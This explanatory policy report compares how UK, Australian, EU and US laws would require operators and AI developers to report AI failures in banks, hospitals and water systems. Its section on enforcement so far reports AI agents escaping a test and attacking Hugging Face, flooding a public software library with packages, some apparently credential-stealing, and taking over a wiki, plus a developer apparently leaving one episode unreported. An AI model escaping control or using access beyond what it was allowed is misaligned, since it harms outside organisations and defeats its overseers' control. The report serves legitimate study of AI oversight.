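Britain's Network and Information SystemsRegulations already require operators of essential services to report incidents within 72 hours. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would also require a first notice within 24 hours and extend the rules to more suppliers. Unlike CIRCIA, the British rules cover failures that no attacker caused, because they define an incident by its adverse effect on an operator's computer systems.

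The campaign group PauseAI UK (2026) told Parliament in January that the bill neglects AI. Under the bill, regulators would judge how serious an incident was by how much disruption it caused, how many users it affected, how long it lasted and how large an area it covered. A new kind of AI failure would therefore be recorded as an ordinary disruption, and the same model could fail in the same way elsewhere. The group also objected that the bill would not send reports to the AI Security Institute, the government body with the most expertise in frontier models.

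PauseAI UK proposed that operators should give details of any AI system involved in a reported incident, and that the national incident response team should pass the technical information to the institute within 72 hours. It also wanted regulators to treat a new kind of AI failure as a sign of a serious incident, even if staff prevented the harm. The group campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, so it has a reason to stress the danger. But its first two proposals would be useful even to someone who thinks the danger is small, and they add a few lines to a report the operator already has to write.

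The proposal about unseen failures would be harder to apply because a water company can't know what has gone wrong at other companies. PauseAI UK therefore suggests a shared register of known failures and advises operators to report when in doubt. That would produce many reports of minor faults. A regulator might accept this for a year or two to learn what AI failures look like, then raise the threshold.

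The government's own case for the bill supports better information about causes. At its second reading in January, the minister Ian Murray said the reports should help agencies warn other organisations before they are attacked too. Other companies can't work out what to check from a warning that a water company lost service for six hours, so they need to know which product failed and how.

PauseAI UK considered the lack of a fallback requirement the bill's most important weakness. The bill would not require operators to be able to switch off a compromised AI system, or to keep the service running afterwards. Without a fallback, the group argued, an operator might leave a dangerous system running because the alternative was a blackout. A reporting deadline would not affect that choice, which the operator faces long before anyone writes a report.

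Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act covers 11 sectors, including energy and water. Operators must report a cyber incident within 12 hours if it has a significant effect on an essential service, and within 72 hours if the effect is less serious. The act concerns unauthorised access to computers, changes or interference, so wrong advice from an approved AI tool would usually not have to be reported under it.

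Another part of the act may be more useful for AI. It requires many operators to keep a written risk management programme that covers their dependence on suppliers as well as cyberattacks, staff and physical hazards, as Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues explain. An operator could record there which models its products use and what it would do without them. The law is neutral about technology and doesn't specifically require these details. A regulator that wanted to know how many utilities relied on one model could start by requesting this information.

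## Banks and their shared technology suppliers under EU and UK law

Every bank in the EU must give financial regulators a register of its contracts with technology suppliers, so regulators can see how many banks rely on the same supplier. EU regulators also oversee 19 suppliers directly, and British regulators oversee nine. Neither list includes OpenAI or Anthropic, so this oversight reaches frontier models mainly through the cloud companies that sell them.

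The EU's rules come from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and crypto companies. DORA treats any outside company that provides these firms with cloud computing, software, data analytics or networks as a technology supplier, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* A developer that sells a bank access to its model is almost certainly a technology supplier too. DORA already applies, but the EU has delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, as Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*.

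### The register of contracts

Suppose a bank buys a tool that screens payments for fraud. The vendor built it on a frontier model that runs in a cloud company's data centres. The bank must record in its register the vendor, the function the tool supports and how hard the vendor would be to replace. Because payments are a critical function, the bank must also list the subcontractors whose failure would interrupt the service, in this case the cloud company and the model's developer. National regulators collect the registers every year and pass them to the three EU supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and markets.

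If banks fill in their registers correctly, the authorities can count how many of them depend on the same model for payments, which no one can do for American hospitals. But a bank knows only what its vendor tells it about subcontractors, and it doesn't have to trace the subcontractors behind a tool that only summarises meetings. The registers also miss public chatbots that staff use without approval, because there is no contract to record.

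### Which incidents banks must report, and when

Under DORA, an incident is major if it affects a critical service and passes at least two thresholds. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, list several: more than 10 percent of users or 100,000 clients affected, a duration of over 24 hours, effects in two or more EU countries, and a cost above €100,000. Two hours of downtime in a critical service also passes the duration threshold. A malicious break-in to a critical service that could lead to data loss is major even if it passes no other threshold.

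Suppose the model behind the fraud tool fails at 9 a.m. on a Monday, delaying payments in France and Belgium for three hours. The incident is major because of the length of the downtime and because it affects two countries. If the bank classifies it as major at noon, the following deadlines apply.

| Report | Deadline | In this example | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 4 hours after the bank classifies the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of noticing it | Monday, 4 p.m. | What happened, which thresholds it passed, whether it began at a supplier |
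| Intermediate | 72 hours after the initial report | Thursday, 4 p.m. | The effects so far and the bank's response |
| Final | One month after the latest intermediate report | About a month later | Root cause, repairs and cost |

DORA covers incidents that involve no attacker, such as an ordinary outage at a developer. The proposed US rule for critical infrastructure would leave out such an outage. Banks must also count two or more smaller incidents as one major incident if they occur within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together pass the thresholds.

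Wrong output from an AI model is harder to classify as an incident. DORA defines an incident as an event that compromises the security of computer systems and harms data or services. A model that clears fraudulent payments while running normally harms the service, but a bank could argue that its systems remained secure. The standard list of root causes includes malicious actions, system failures and human error but has no entry for AI.

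The bank, not the developer, reports the incident. If one model's failure stopped tools working at 50 banks, the authorities might receive 50 reports naming 15 vendors. They could use the registers to trace the failures to one developer, provided the vendors had told the banks whose model their tools used.

### Tests and exit plans

Banks must test the systems behind their critical functions at least once a year. Regulators also select some firms, mostly large ones, to undergo a tougher test at least every three years. In this test, which can include suppliers, specialists simulate real attacks on live systems.

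A bank needs a written and tested plan for leaving each supplier that supports a critical function without interrupting the service. The contract must include a transition period during which the supplier keeps providing its services. That period would help if a developer retired a model, but not if a government banned it.

### The suppliers on the two lists

In November 2025 the three European Supervisory Authorities published their first list of critical suppliers, after studying the registers and assessing each candidate with national regulators (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). They consider how many financial firms rely on a supplier, how important those firms are, whether the supplier supports critical functions, and how easily firms could replace it. Indirect reliance through subcontractors also counts. The authorities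 must update the list every year, so a newer one may be available.

Britain's Treasury designated four cloud companies as critical third parties from 13 July 2026 and five more suppliers on 17 November, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026).

| Main business | EU list, November 2025 | UK designations, July and November 2026 |
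|---|---|---|
| Cloud and software | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle |
| Data centres and networks | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Digital Realty (InterXion), Equinix, Orange | None |
| IT services | Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT DATA, Tata Consultancy Services | None |
| Financial data and technology | Bloomberg, FIS, LSEG Data and Risk | BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge, Form3 |

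Google comes closest to being a listed frontier developer, because it trains Gemini and owns a designated cloud company that sells the model. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud, and Amazon sells Claude through its own. If a bank uses Claude through Amazon, regulators can ask Amazon how it keeps the service running and manages its subcontractors. They have no such direct power over Anthropic, which decides when to change the model. If the bank buys from Anthropic directly, only the bank's own duties apply.

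The EU based its list of critical suppliers on registers from 2025, when probably few banks relied on a frontier model for a critical function. The list also leaves out some older kinds of supplier. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) cites a global outage on the day the list was published as evidence that companies outside it matter too. That outage was at Cloudflare, whose network many websites, including ChatGPT's, depend on.

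A supplier can also volunteer for EU oversight, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. A developer might do so to reassure banks, though it would have to accept inspections and pay fees.

### What the overseers can demand

One of the three EU authorities leads the oversight of each supplier. It works with national regulators in joint teams that analyse risks every year and inspect premises. If a supplier withholds information or blocks an inspection, the lead authority can impose a daily penalty of up to 1 percent of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. The authority can only recommend how to fix a weakness, but national regulators can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using the supplier.

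In Britain, the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) share oversight of designated suppliers. They can gather information, assess a supplier's resilience, and make and enforce rules for it, according to the government's announcement, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. They can also publicly censure a supplier or restrict its services to financial firms. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) says that designation is not authorisation, and that oversight covers only the resilience of services to UK financial firms.

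The British regime puts more of the reporting on the supplier. After a serious disruption, a designated company must send initial, intermediate and final reports to the regulators and the affected firms. It must send the first without undue delay but, unlike DORA, the rules set no deadline in hours. Cloud companies in the EU have separate reporting duties under the EU's general cybersecurity law. If Britain designated a frontier developer, banks would hear about a failure from the company best placed to explain it, perhaps before they had noticed it themselves.

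Five suppliers are on both the EU and UK lists and could face the same questions twice. Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026) reports that UK and EU regulators agreed in January to cooperate on oversight.

### How concentrated AI in finance is

The best recent figures come from a Bank of England and FCA survey of 196 firms, published in October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that outside suppliers provided 39 percent of the firms' AI systems and 53 percent of those the firms considered highly material, up from 35 percent in 2024. The three largest cloud and computing companies accounted for 79 percent of reported relationships. The regulators caution that different firms answered in different years, so the trend is rough.

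Banks are still cautious about letting AI act alone. Of the 105 firms that answered the detailed questions, 80 percent had deployed agents, but only 2 percent had given any agent broad autonomy. No more than 9 percent expected to use agents for sensitive work, such as starting payments, within a year.

Firms also know less about the AI they buy than about the AI they build. In *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026), 24 percent of firms reported deep knowledge of outside suppliers' AI, compared with 77 percent for their own, and 81 percent relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. Forty percent rated critical dependence on suppliers as a high or severe concern, and 63 percent did so for the next one to three years.

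Cloud services may still be more concentrated than models. Central Banking's *AI is a double-edged sword for cyber security* reports that in the 2024 survey, the top three suppliers accounted for 73 percent of cloud services but only 44 percent of models. This supports starting with the cloud companies, which often host the models. It is a weaker reason to stop with them, because a bad model update could affect banks on several clouds even if every data centre was working.

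The Bank of England said in its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* that frontier AI was deepening connections across finance "through common technologies and providers". The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, similarly warned in October 2025 about dependence on a few suppliers of models, chips and cloud services.

The UK Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended designating AI companies as well as cloud providers as critical third parties, according to FIN's *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026). The committee also accused the Bank of England of waiting to see what happened, a description Breeden (2026) rejected on the Bank's behalf in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. The Treasury has since designated nine companies, none of them mainly an AI developer, and told the committee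 it would designate "only a small number" (HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime*). A designation takes about six months, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties*, so a developer that the regulators recommended now would come under oversight in mid-2027.

Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank will include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 test of how financial firms withstand disruption. In October, the industry simulated an outage at a global cloud company, and a December exercise will test how authorities coordinate during several AI incidents at once.

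### Impact tolerances

UK financial firms must name their important business services, such as sending payments, and set an impact tolerance for each. The tolerance is the most disruption the service could suffer before the harm became intolerable, and it must include a time limit. Since March 2025, the rules have required firms to be able to stay within their tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios.

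A tolerance applies to the service, not to the tool behind it. If a bank sets a 24-hour limit on disruption to its payments service and its fraud tool fails, the bank might take 6 hours to switch to a second model and another 10 to clear the backlog. Payments are back to normal after 16 hours, within the limit. If switching takes 15 hours and the backlog grows in proportion, clearing it takes 25 hours. The disruption lasts 40 hours, 16 hours over the limit.

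This approach works even if nobody can predict how a model will fail, because the bank plans for losing the service whatever the cause. But each firm sets its own limit, so twenty banks could lose payments on the same day and each could stay within its limit. Testing for failures with a common cause therefore has to cover the whole sector, as the Bank of England's tests do.

### Tolerances for harms that build up

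An impact tolerance applies when a service stops. Gomez and colleagues propose using tolerances for AI harms that continue at a low level while the service runs normally. They devised eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents governments should escalate, and tested them on ten cases. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear AI cause, but poorly for harms that accumulate.

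One example is psychological harm to chatbot users. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, showed signs of severe mental distress. No single conversation marks the start of such a problem. Regulators would be on constant alert if they treated the problem's existence as an incident, but they might never act if they waited for one dramatic event.

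Banks face a similar problem with fraud, since some fraud happens every day. They track their losses and escalate when the losses exceed an agreed level. Gomez and colleagues would do the same for AI. Companies would first agree on definitions so that developers' figures could be compared, then measure the harm continuously, and finally set the level of harm, or the rise over a given period, that required a report.

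The earlier hospital example shows how a threshold could work. A fault spoils one in 200 discharge summaries at 100 hospitals that use the same tool. Suppose that about one summary in 1,000 has a serious omission even without the fault. Each week, reviewers check 1,000 summaries chosen at random from all the hospitals, and five or more serious omissions trigger a report.

| Situation | Omissions reviewers would find on average | Chance of a report that week |
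|---|---|---|
| No fault | 1 | 0.4%, or one false alarm in about five years |
| Fault, and reviewers notice every omission | 6 | 71% |
| Fault, and reviewers notice half | 3 | 18% |

If reviewers made no mistakes, the chance of a report within two weeks would be about 92 percent. The fault would have spoiled 420 summaries by then, compared with 1,500 by the time ECRI received its fifth voluntary report. At 10 minutes a summary, the checks would take about 167 hours a week in total, or 100 minutes per hospital. No hospital could detect the fault this quickly from its own ten summaries.

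The threshold depends heavily on the baseline. If the vendor recalculated the normal rate every month, omissions could rise by 10 percent a month and more than triple in a year without looking abnormal. A fixed ceiling would prevent this. A tool that was bad from the start would also look normal, so hospitals would still have to test it before use.

Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that there are too few recorded AI incidents to set reliable baselines and that developers hold most of the data. They warn that without common definitions, each developer would in effect set its own baseline. Their proposal is still an outline, and nobody has shown that it works on live data from several developers.

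### Would the model suit hospitals and water companies?

Impact tolerances would be the easiest part to copy, since a hospital can set a limit on how long discharge summaries may be delayed without having any power over the AI developer. Water companies already work within limits on chlorine and could add a limit on how long a plant may run without its AI tools. Small operators would mainly need help with practice drills, which take staff away from their ordinary work.

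A register would take more work. If each of the roughly 50,000 US community water systems spent 20 hours a year on it, the total would be a million hours, or about 500 full-time jobs. Many small systems would still not know whose model their software used. Requiring vendors to list their customers and the models they supply would take less work. If 300 vendors spent 200 hours each, the total would be 60,000 hours, or about 30 jobs.

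Direct oversight requires new legal power in most places. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let regulators designate critical suppliers to essential services, including health care and water. In the US, the Environmental Protection Agency withdrew its instruction to check water systems' cybersecurity after a court challenge, so it would almost certainly need Congress to act before it could inspect a frontier developer. For hospitals, the US government could start by attaching conditions to Medicare payments. These would bind the hospital and might influence the vendor through the hospital's contracts.

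The number of staff needed to supervise frontier developers looks manageable. PayTechLaw reports that the EU authorities planned for about 30 supervisors to oversee 19 suppliers, not counting staff at national regulators. At that ratio, six frontier developers would need about ten supervisors. It would be harder to find people who understand frontier models and pay them enough to stay.

A more serious objection is that financial oversight concentrates on keeping services running. In a hospital, a model that is always available but leaves out drug allergies may be more dangerous than one that stops, because staff notice a stoppage. A health regulator would therefore have to examine updates and error rates as well as outages. Hospital managers might also become complacent if they took designation to mean that the government had approved the model. The costs of designation could be harder for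 a new competitor to bear than for an established developer.

Separate regimes for banks, hospitals, power and water would also mean four sets of inspectors examining the same developer. One team could examine the developer for all four sectors and share its findings, while each sector's regulator sets its own tolerances.

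## The EU AI Act's rules on serious incidents

The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell AI systems for certain sensitive uses (Article 73) and companies that train the most capable models (Article 55) to report serious incidents. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules that determine which systems fall under Article 73, so for now only Article 55 has much practical effect.

### Who reports, and to whom

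The Act calls a company a "provider" if it develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. The provider of a hospital's triage product is usually the vendor, and the provider of the model inside it is the developer. If OpenAI sells a finished product built on its own model, it is the provider of both. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, such as a hospital or a water company. (Confusingly, the Act also uses the word "operator", but for vendors and importers as well as deployers.)

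Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority (the national body that checks products on sale) in the country where the incident happened. Article 55 requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk to report to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, so this category roughly matches frontier models. If an update to such a model made a high-risk triage product dangerous, the product's vendor might have to report under Article 73 and the model's developer under Article 55.

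An operator can become a provider without meaning to. If a water company uses a general AI office assistant to block unsafe chlorine doses, it has given the assistant a high-risk purpose. Article 25 then treats the company as the provider, so it would have to report serious incidents itself.

### The four harms

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four harms:

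- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

An incident counts as serious under the Act only if the harm happens, so the penicillin dose that a nurse stopped in time would not qualify, however dangerous the fault in the AI tool.

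The word "indirectly" widens the definition. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes an example from the Commission's September 2025 draft guidance on Article 73, in which an AI system gets a medical analysis wrong and the harm follows from a clinician's later decision. An AI system can therefore indirectly cause a serious incident even when a doctor makes the final decision. This matters a great deal in hospitals, where AI mostly affects patients through decisions that staff make. The provider must report the incident if a causal link is reasonably likely, even without proof.

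The Act required the European Commission to issue the guidance by 2 August 2025, but it is apparently still a draft. The Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments until 7 November. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has complained that the definition's terms are vague. Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* argues that the draft focuses on single events and misses harm that builds up across many small ones. For example, hospitals would find it hard to report a model that omits follow-up appointments slightly more often.

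### Would a 14-hour outage count?

Suppose the model behind an emergency department's triage tool fails at 6 p.m. and comes back at 8 a.m., so staff sort patients by hand all night. Waits lengthen, but nobody suffers serious harm and the hospital loses no data or equipment.

The hospital probably counts as critical infrastructure. The Act takes its definition from the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, an EU law that covers whatever is necessary for providing an essential service, including health care. The disruption may well be serious too, but the Act also requires it to be irreversible, and the department is working as before by breakfast. On the ordinary meaning of "irreversible", the outage does not qualify. A 14-hour blackout would not qualify either if the power came back and no equipment had burned out.

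The provider has only two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, and it can rarely know that soon whether the damage will be permanent. Lawmakers therefore presumably wanted to hear about disruptions that might turn out to be irreversible. That is a reason to report an outage that is still going on with no end in sight, but not one that is already over. Calling a finished outage irreversible because the lost hours never come back would make every disruption irreversible and the word redundant. Final guidance could settle borderline cases, but it could not remove the word "irreversible" from the Act.

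The outage might still count as a serious incident if it caused one of the other harms. If a stroke patient waited three hours too long that night and was left disabled, the vendor would have to report serious harm to health. But someone would first have to find that patient in the night's records and connect the delay with the missing tool. A model failure that slowed 100 hospitals at once could therefore lead to no report under Article 73, or to one report about one patient.

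### Deadlines and the investigation

Article 73 sets different deadlines for reporting serious incidents, depending on the type of harm. Article 55 requires developers to report them "without undue delay" but gives no specific deadline. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI specifies deadlines in days.

| Harm | Vendor's deadline under Article 73 | Developer's deadline under the Code |
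|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | Not listed | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

These are maximum periods, and a vendor that has already established a link between its system and the incident must report immediately. The vendor's period starts when it learns of the incident. The developer's period under the Code starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, which could be much later if the vendor is slow to tell it. Vendors may submit an incomplete report first and complete it later.

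After reporting, the vendor must investigate without delay, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authorities before it carries out any test that alters the system in a way that could hide the cause. Preserving the evidence is easy with a scanner in a locked room, but harder when a developer can replace the model that the vendor's product runs on. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report, and must notify the Commission immediately.

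Operators also have duties under Article 26. A hospital that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the vendor, then the importer or distributor and the authority. If it cannot reach the vendor, it takes over the vendor's duty to report. It must also suspend its use of a system it has reason to think is dangerous, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The log requirement would be an improvement for investigators.

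### Which hospital and utility systems are high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists the uses, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and software that triages emergency patients. Annex I lists product laws, including the one on medical devices. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device before it goes on sale. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives robot-assisted surgery as an example.

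The 2026 amendment changed the definition of a safety component. A component now counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger health and safety. Tools used solely for non-safety purposes such as convenience, efficiency or helping users do not count, unless their failure would be dangerous. This exception matters because a routine efficiency tool can operate close to something hazardous.

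| System | Probably high-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor that shuts a water main before it bursts | Yes | Its purpose is safety |
| Office assistant that an engineer asks about chlorine | No | The vendor does not intend it as a safety component |
| The same assistant, sold for setting chlorine doses | Yes | A failure could endanger health |
| Emergency triage software | Yes | Annex III names it |
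| Software that looks for tumours in scans | Usually | It is a medical device that needs outside assessment |
| Tool that writes consultation notes | Usually not | It is on neither list unless device law covers it |

The results for hospitals look much like those in the US. The reporting duty mostly doesn't cover writing notes, which is the most common use of language models, or the chatbots that doctors consult informally.

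### Reports that go somewhere else

Even for high-risk systems, some older laws take precedence over Article 73. The vendor of an AI medical device uses Article 73 only to report breaches of fundamental rights, for example if a scan reader works worse for one ethnic group in a way that amounts to unlawful discrimination. It reports deaths and injuries to the medical device authorities, with similar deadlines of 15, 10 and 2 days. Patients lose little from this, because device law also covers incidents that *might* have led to death or serious harm. A near miss with an AI scan reader can therefore be reportable when the same near miss with triage software is not.

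A similar exception covers Annex III systems whose providers already have equivalent duties under other EU laws. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025), the draft guidance cites the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, which requires a first report within 24 hours. Energy and water companies would then report only incidents involving fundamental rights under Article 73. Latham & Watkins reports that the same limit applies where NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity law, already applies.

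The exception avoids duplicate paperwork, but it means reports of the worst utility failures go to authorities that supervise resilience or cybersecurity and may have little interest in which model was involved. The exception applies only if the *provider* has the other reporting duty, so a small vendor that sells pressure-monitoring AI to a water company may still owe the full report even though its customer does not.

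Article 73 does not apply directly to cars, trains, ships or, since July, machinery, which have their own product laws. The Commission must write matching requirements for AI in machinery by August 2028.

If the same company made both the model and the high-risk system, it reports serious incidents to the AI Office, which passes the information on to a national authority. This rule would cover a frontier developer selling its own triage product, provided the product was not a medical device. It does not cover safety components in utilities, so those reports still go to national authorities regardless of who trained the model.

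### What applies in December 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to start. It delayed those rules by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the uses in Annex III, and by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, for regulated products.

The delay does not affect Article 73, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that the delay covers only three sections of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in another chapter. But Article 73 binds providers of "high-risk" systems, and Article 6, which decides which systems are high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. Article 73 therefore seems to bind no providers until Article 6 applies.

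This is an inference, and no court appears to have tested it. Under Article 111, the Act will cover high-risk systems already on sale before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A triage tool on the market today is therefore exempt, and may stay exempt well after December 2027. A lawyer for an injured patient could argue that lawmakers must have meant Article 73 to apply, because they postponed three sections by number and did not postpone it, but Article 111 makes that hard to maintain. The position on the operator's duties in Article 26 is clearer, because those duties are in a postponed section.

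The exemption for older systems is generous, since a vendor that has sold one copy before the deadline can keep selling the same type as long as the design stays the same. Products built on frontier models may lose this exemption sooner than others, because replacing the underlying model could well count as a significant change. This gives vendors a reason to keep an old model running, or to describe a large update as a small one. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, which may include those used in many public hospitals.

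### Was the delay justified?

The case for waiting is mostly practical. Companies were supposed to show compliance by following harmonised standards, which are technical documents that turn the Act's general requirements into tests and procedures. The law firm Cooley says the key standards did not exist. Another firm, COBALT, says the assessment systems and the Commission's guidelines were also unfinished. Forkast reports that by June 2026 only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated the authorities that the Act requires, so vendors might not have known where to report a death in the other 18.

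Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendment delayed the requirements without fixing this. Someone who wants more safety regulation could object that the amendment delayed incident reporting unnecessarily. A company needs standards to show that its system is accurate enough, but not to tell an authority that a patient has died. Lawmakers could have postponed the other requirements and started reporting on time, with the AI Office collecting reports for countries that had no authority yet.

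The second objection is hard to answer. Incident reports are most useful in a technology's first years of wide use, when its faults are least familiar, and many European hospitals may have been running their tools for a long time before the first compulsory report.

The delay also postpones a useful rule about suppliers. Article 25 requires the vendor of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model to agree in writing on what information and technical access the vendor will get. Hospitals have had to negotiate similar terms for themselves.

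### What the Code asks of developers

The duty on model developers has applied since August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before then. Under the Code of Practice, signatories send an initial report within the limits in the table, update it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports cover the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the root cause, as far as the developer knows it. Signatories keep the records for at least five years.

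Signatories also have to make it easier for vendors and users to tell them about incidents. A hospital that suspects the model inside its discharge tool is at fault could then report the problem directly to the model's developer, without going through the tool's vendor, if it knows who the developer is.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, and Meta refused. Meta still has the duty in Article 55 but must meet it another way. The consultant Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the Code goes further than the Act because it calls for developers to consider near misses when they reassess their risks. They do not have to report each near miss. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make it easier for a company's lawyers to approve one.

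The five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches has a weaker legal basis than the other limits in the table. Lawmakers wrote the definition of a serious incident for AI systems and did not adapt it when they added rules for models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) explains that "property" in the fourth harm seems to mean physical objects, so an attack that damages only software might not qualify. The Commission's guidelines for model developers address this by treating serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. Neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court, but the Commission alone enforces these rules and has said how it will interpret them.

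### Reports and enforcement so far

The clearest known report under Article 55 is the one OpenAI made to the AI Office about its agents, which escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI did not formally report an episode in May, in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, in French). Bastians and Herbosch write that some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials, while OpenAI said it could not confirm that its agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

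Accounts conflict over whether OpenAI reported a third case, in which its agents took over a German-language wiki and used it as a forum. Hennis writes that OpenAI filed a report, but Euractiv writes that it did not. Euractiv is more likely to be right, because it was asking the Commission directly what OpenAI had reported. The incident closest to a critical service is a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about the breach.

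The Act may not have required the Hugging Face report. It covers models on the EU market, and the main model involved was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. Bastians and Herbosch think the involvement of a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, brought the incident within the Act, because OpenAI released Sol on 9 July while the incident was under way. An incident that involved only internal models might not be covered. MLex (2026) describes a related dispute about the Act's exemption for research and testing, which does not apply to tests in real-world conditions. Nobody has settled whether a test counts as real-world once the model breaks out of it.

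Bastians and Herbosch would like the reporting duty to cover internal models whose actions have a substantial effect in the EU. They also suggest protecting companies from sanctions when they report incidents, as aviation does for pilots.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for models since August 2026 and can fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. In October it began the first test of those powers, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), over the OpenAI and Anthropic models that had entered outside organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, says the AI Office sent both companies requests for information because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

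According to an article cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the questions cover how many incidents there were, where the EU was affected and what the companies have changed since. Uuk also describes an open letter urging EU leaders to go further if necessary, up to imposing fines and removing models from the market. The Commission does not seem to have fined anyone yet.

### NIS2 and the operator's own report

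The operator would probably have to report the 14-hour outage to an authority anyway, under NIS2. This directive covers medium-sized and large organisations in energy, transport, health, water and other sectors (banks report under DORA instead). It defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services, whether or not there was an attack. The operator must report an incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption to its services or considerable damage to others, even if the disruption is reversible.

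The hospital would send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report a month after that. All three go to the country's cybersecurity response team or another authority the country has chosen. In the early warning, the hospital states whether it suspects a malicious act. The final report gives the likely root cause, which could include the name of the model if the hospital has identified it.

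A cloud company that hosts the model has its own duty to report significant incidents, which under EU rules include the complete loss of a cloud service for more than 30 minutes. A developer that sells access to its model over the internet may also count as a cloud company, though this is unsettled.

Like DORA, NIS2 covers outages and break-ins much better than wrong output. If a triage tool runs normally but ranks patients badly, the hospital could reasonably conclude that it has nothing to report. The directive also takes effect through national laws, and many countries missed the October 2024 deadline for passing them. Most small waterworks fall below its size threshold.

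The reporting system also does not easily show when many operators share one problem. If a model failure hit 20 hospitals in three countries, the hospitals would report to three sets of authorities, which would warn one another if they realised that the incident crossed borders. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, receives a summary of anonymised, aggregated data from each country every three months.

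## What frontier AI developers must report in the United States

No federal law specifically requires US developers of frontier models to report their failures, so California, New York and Illinois have written their own laws. All three are aimed at catastrophes, so a developer would probably not have to report a three-day outage or months of wrong clinical advice. Hospitals and utilities would seldom see the reports that developers do file.

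### Four kinds of incident

California's *SB 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A note-writing tool built on a small model could therefore fall outside the law.

The law is mainly about catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

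- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

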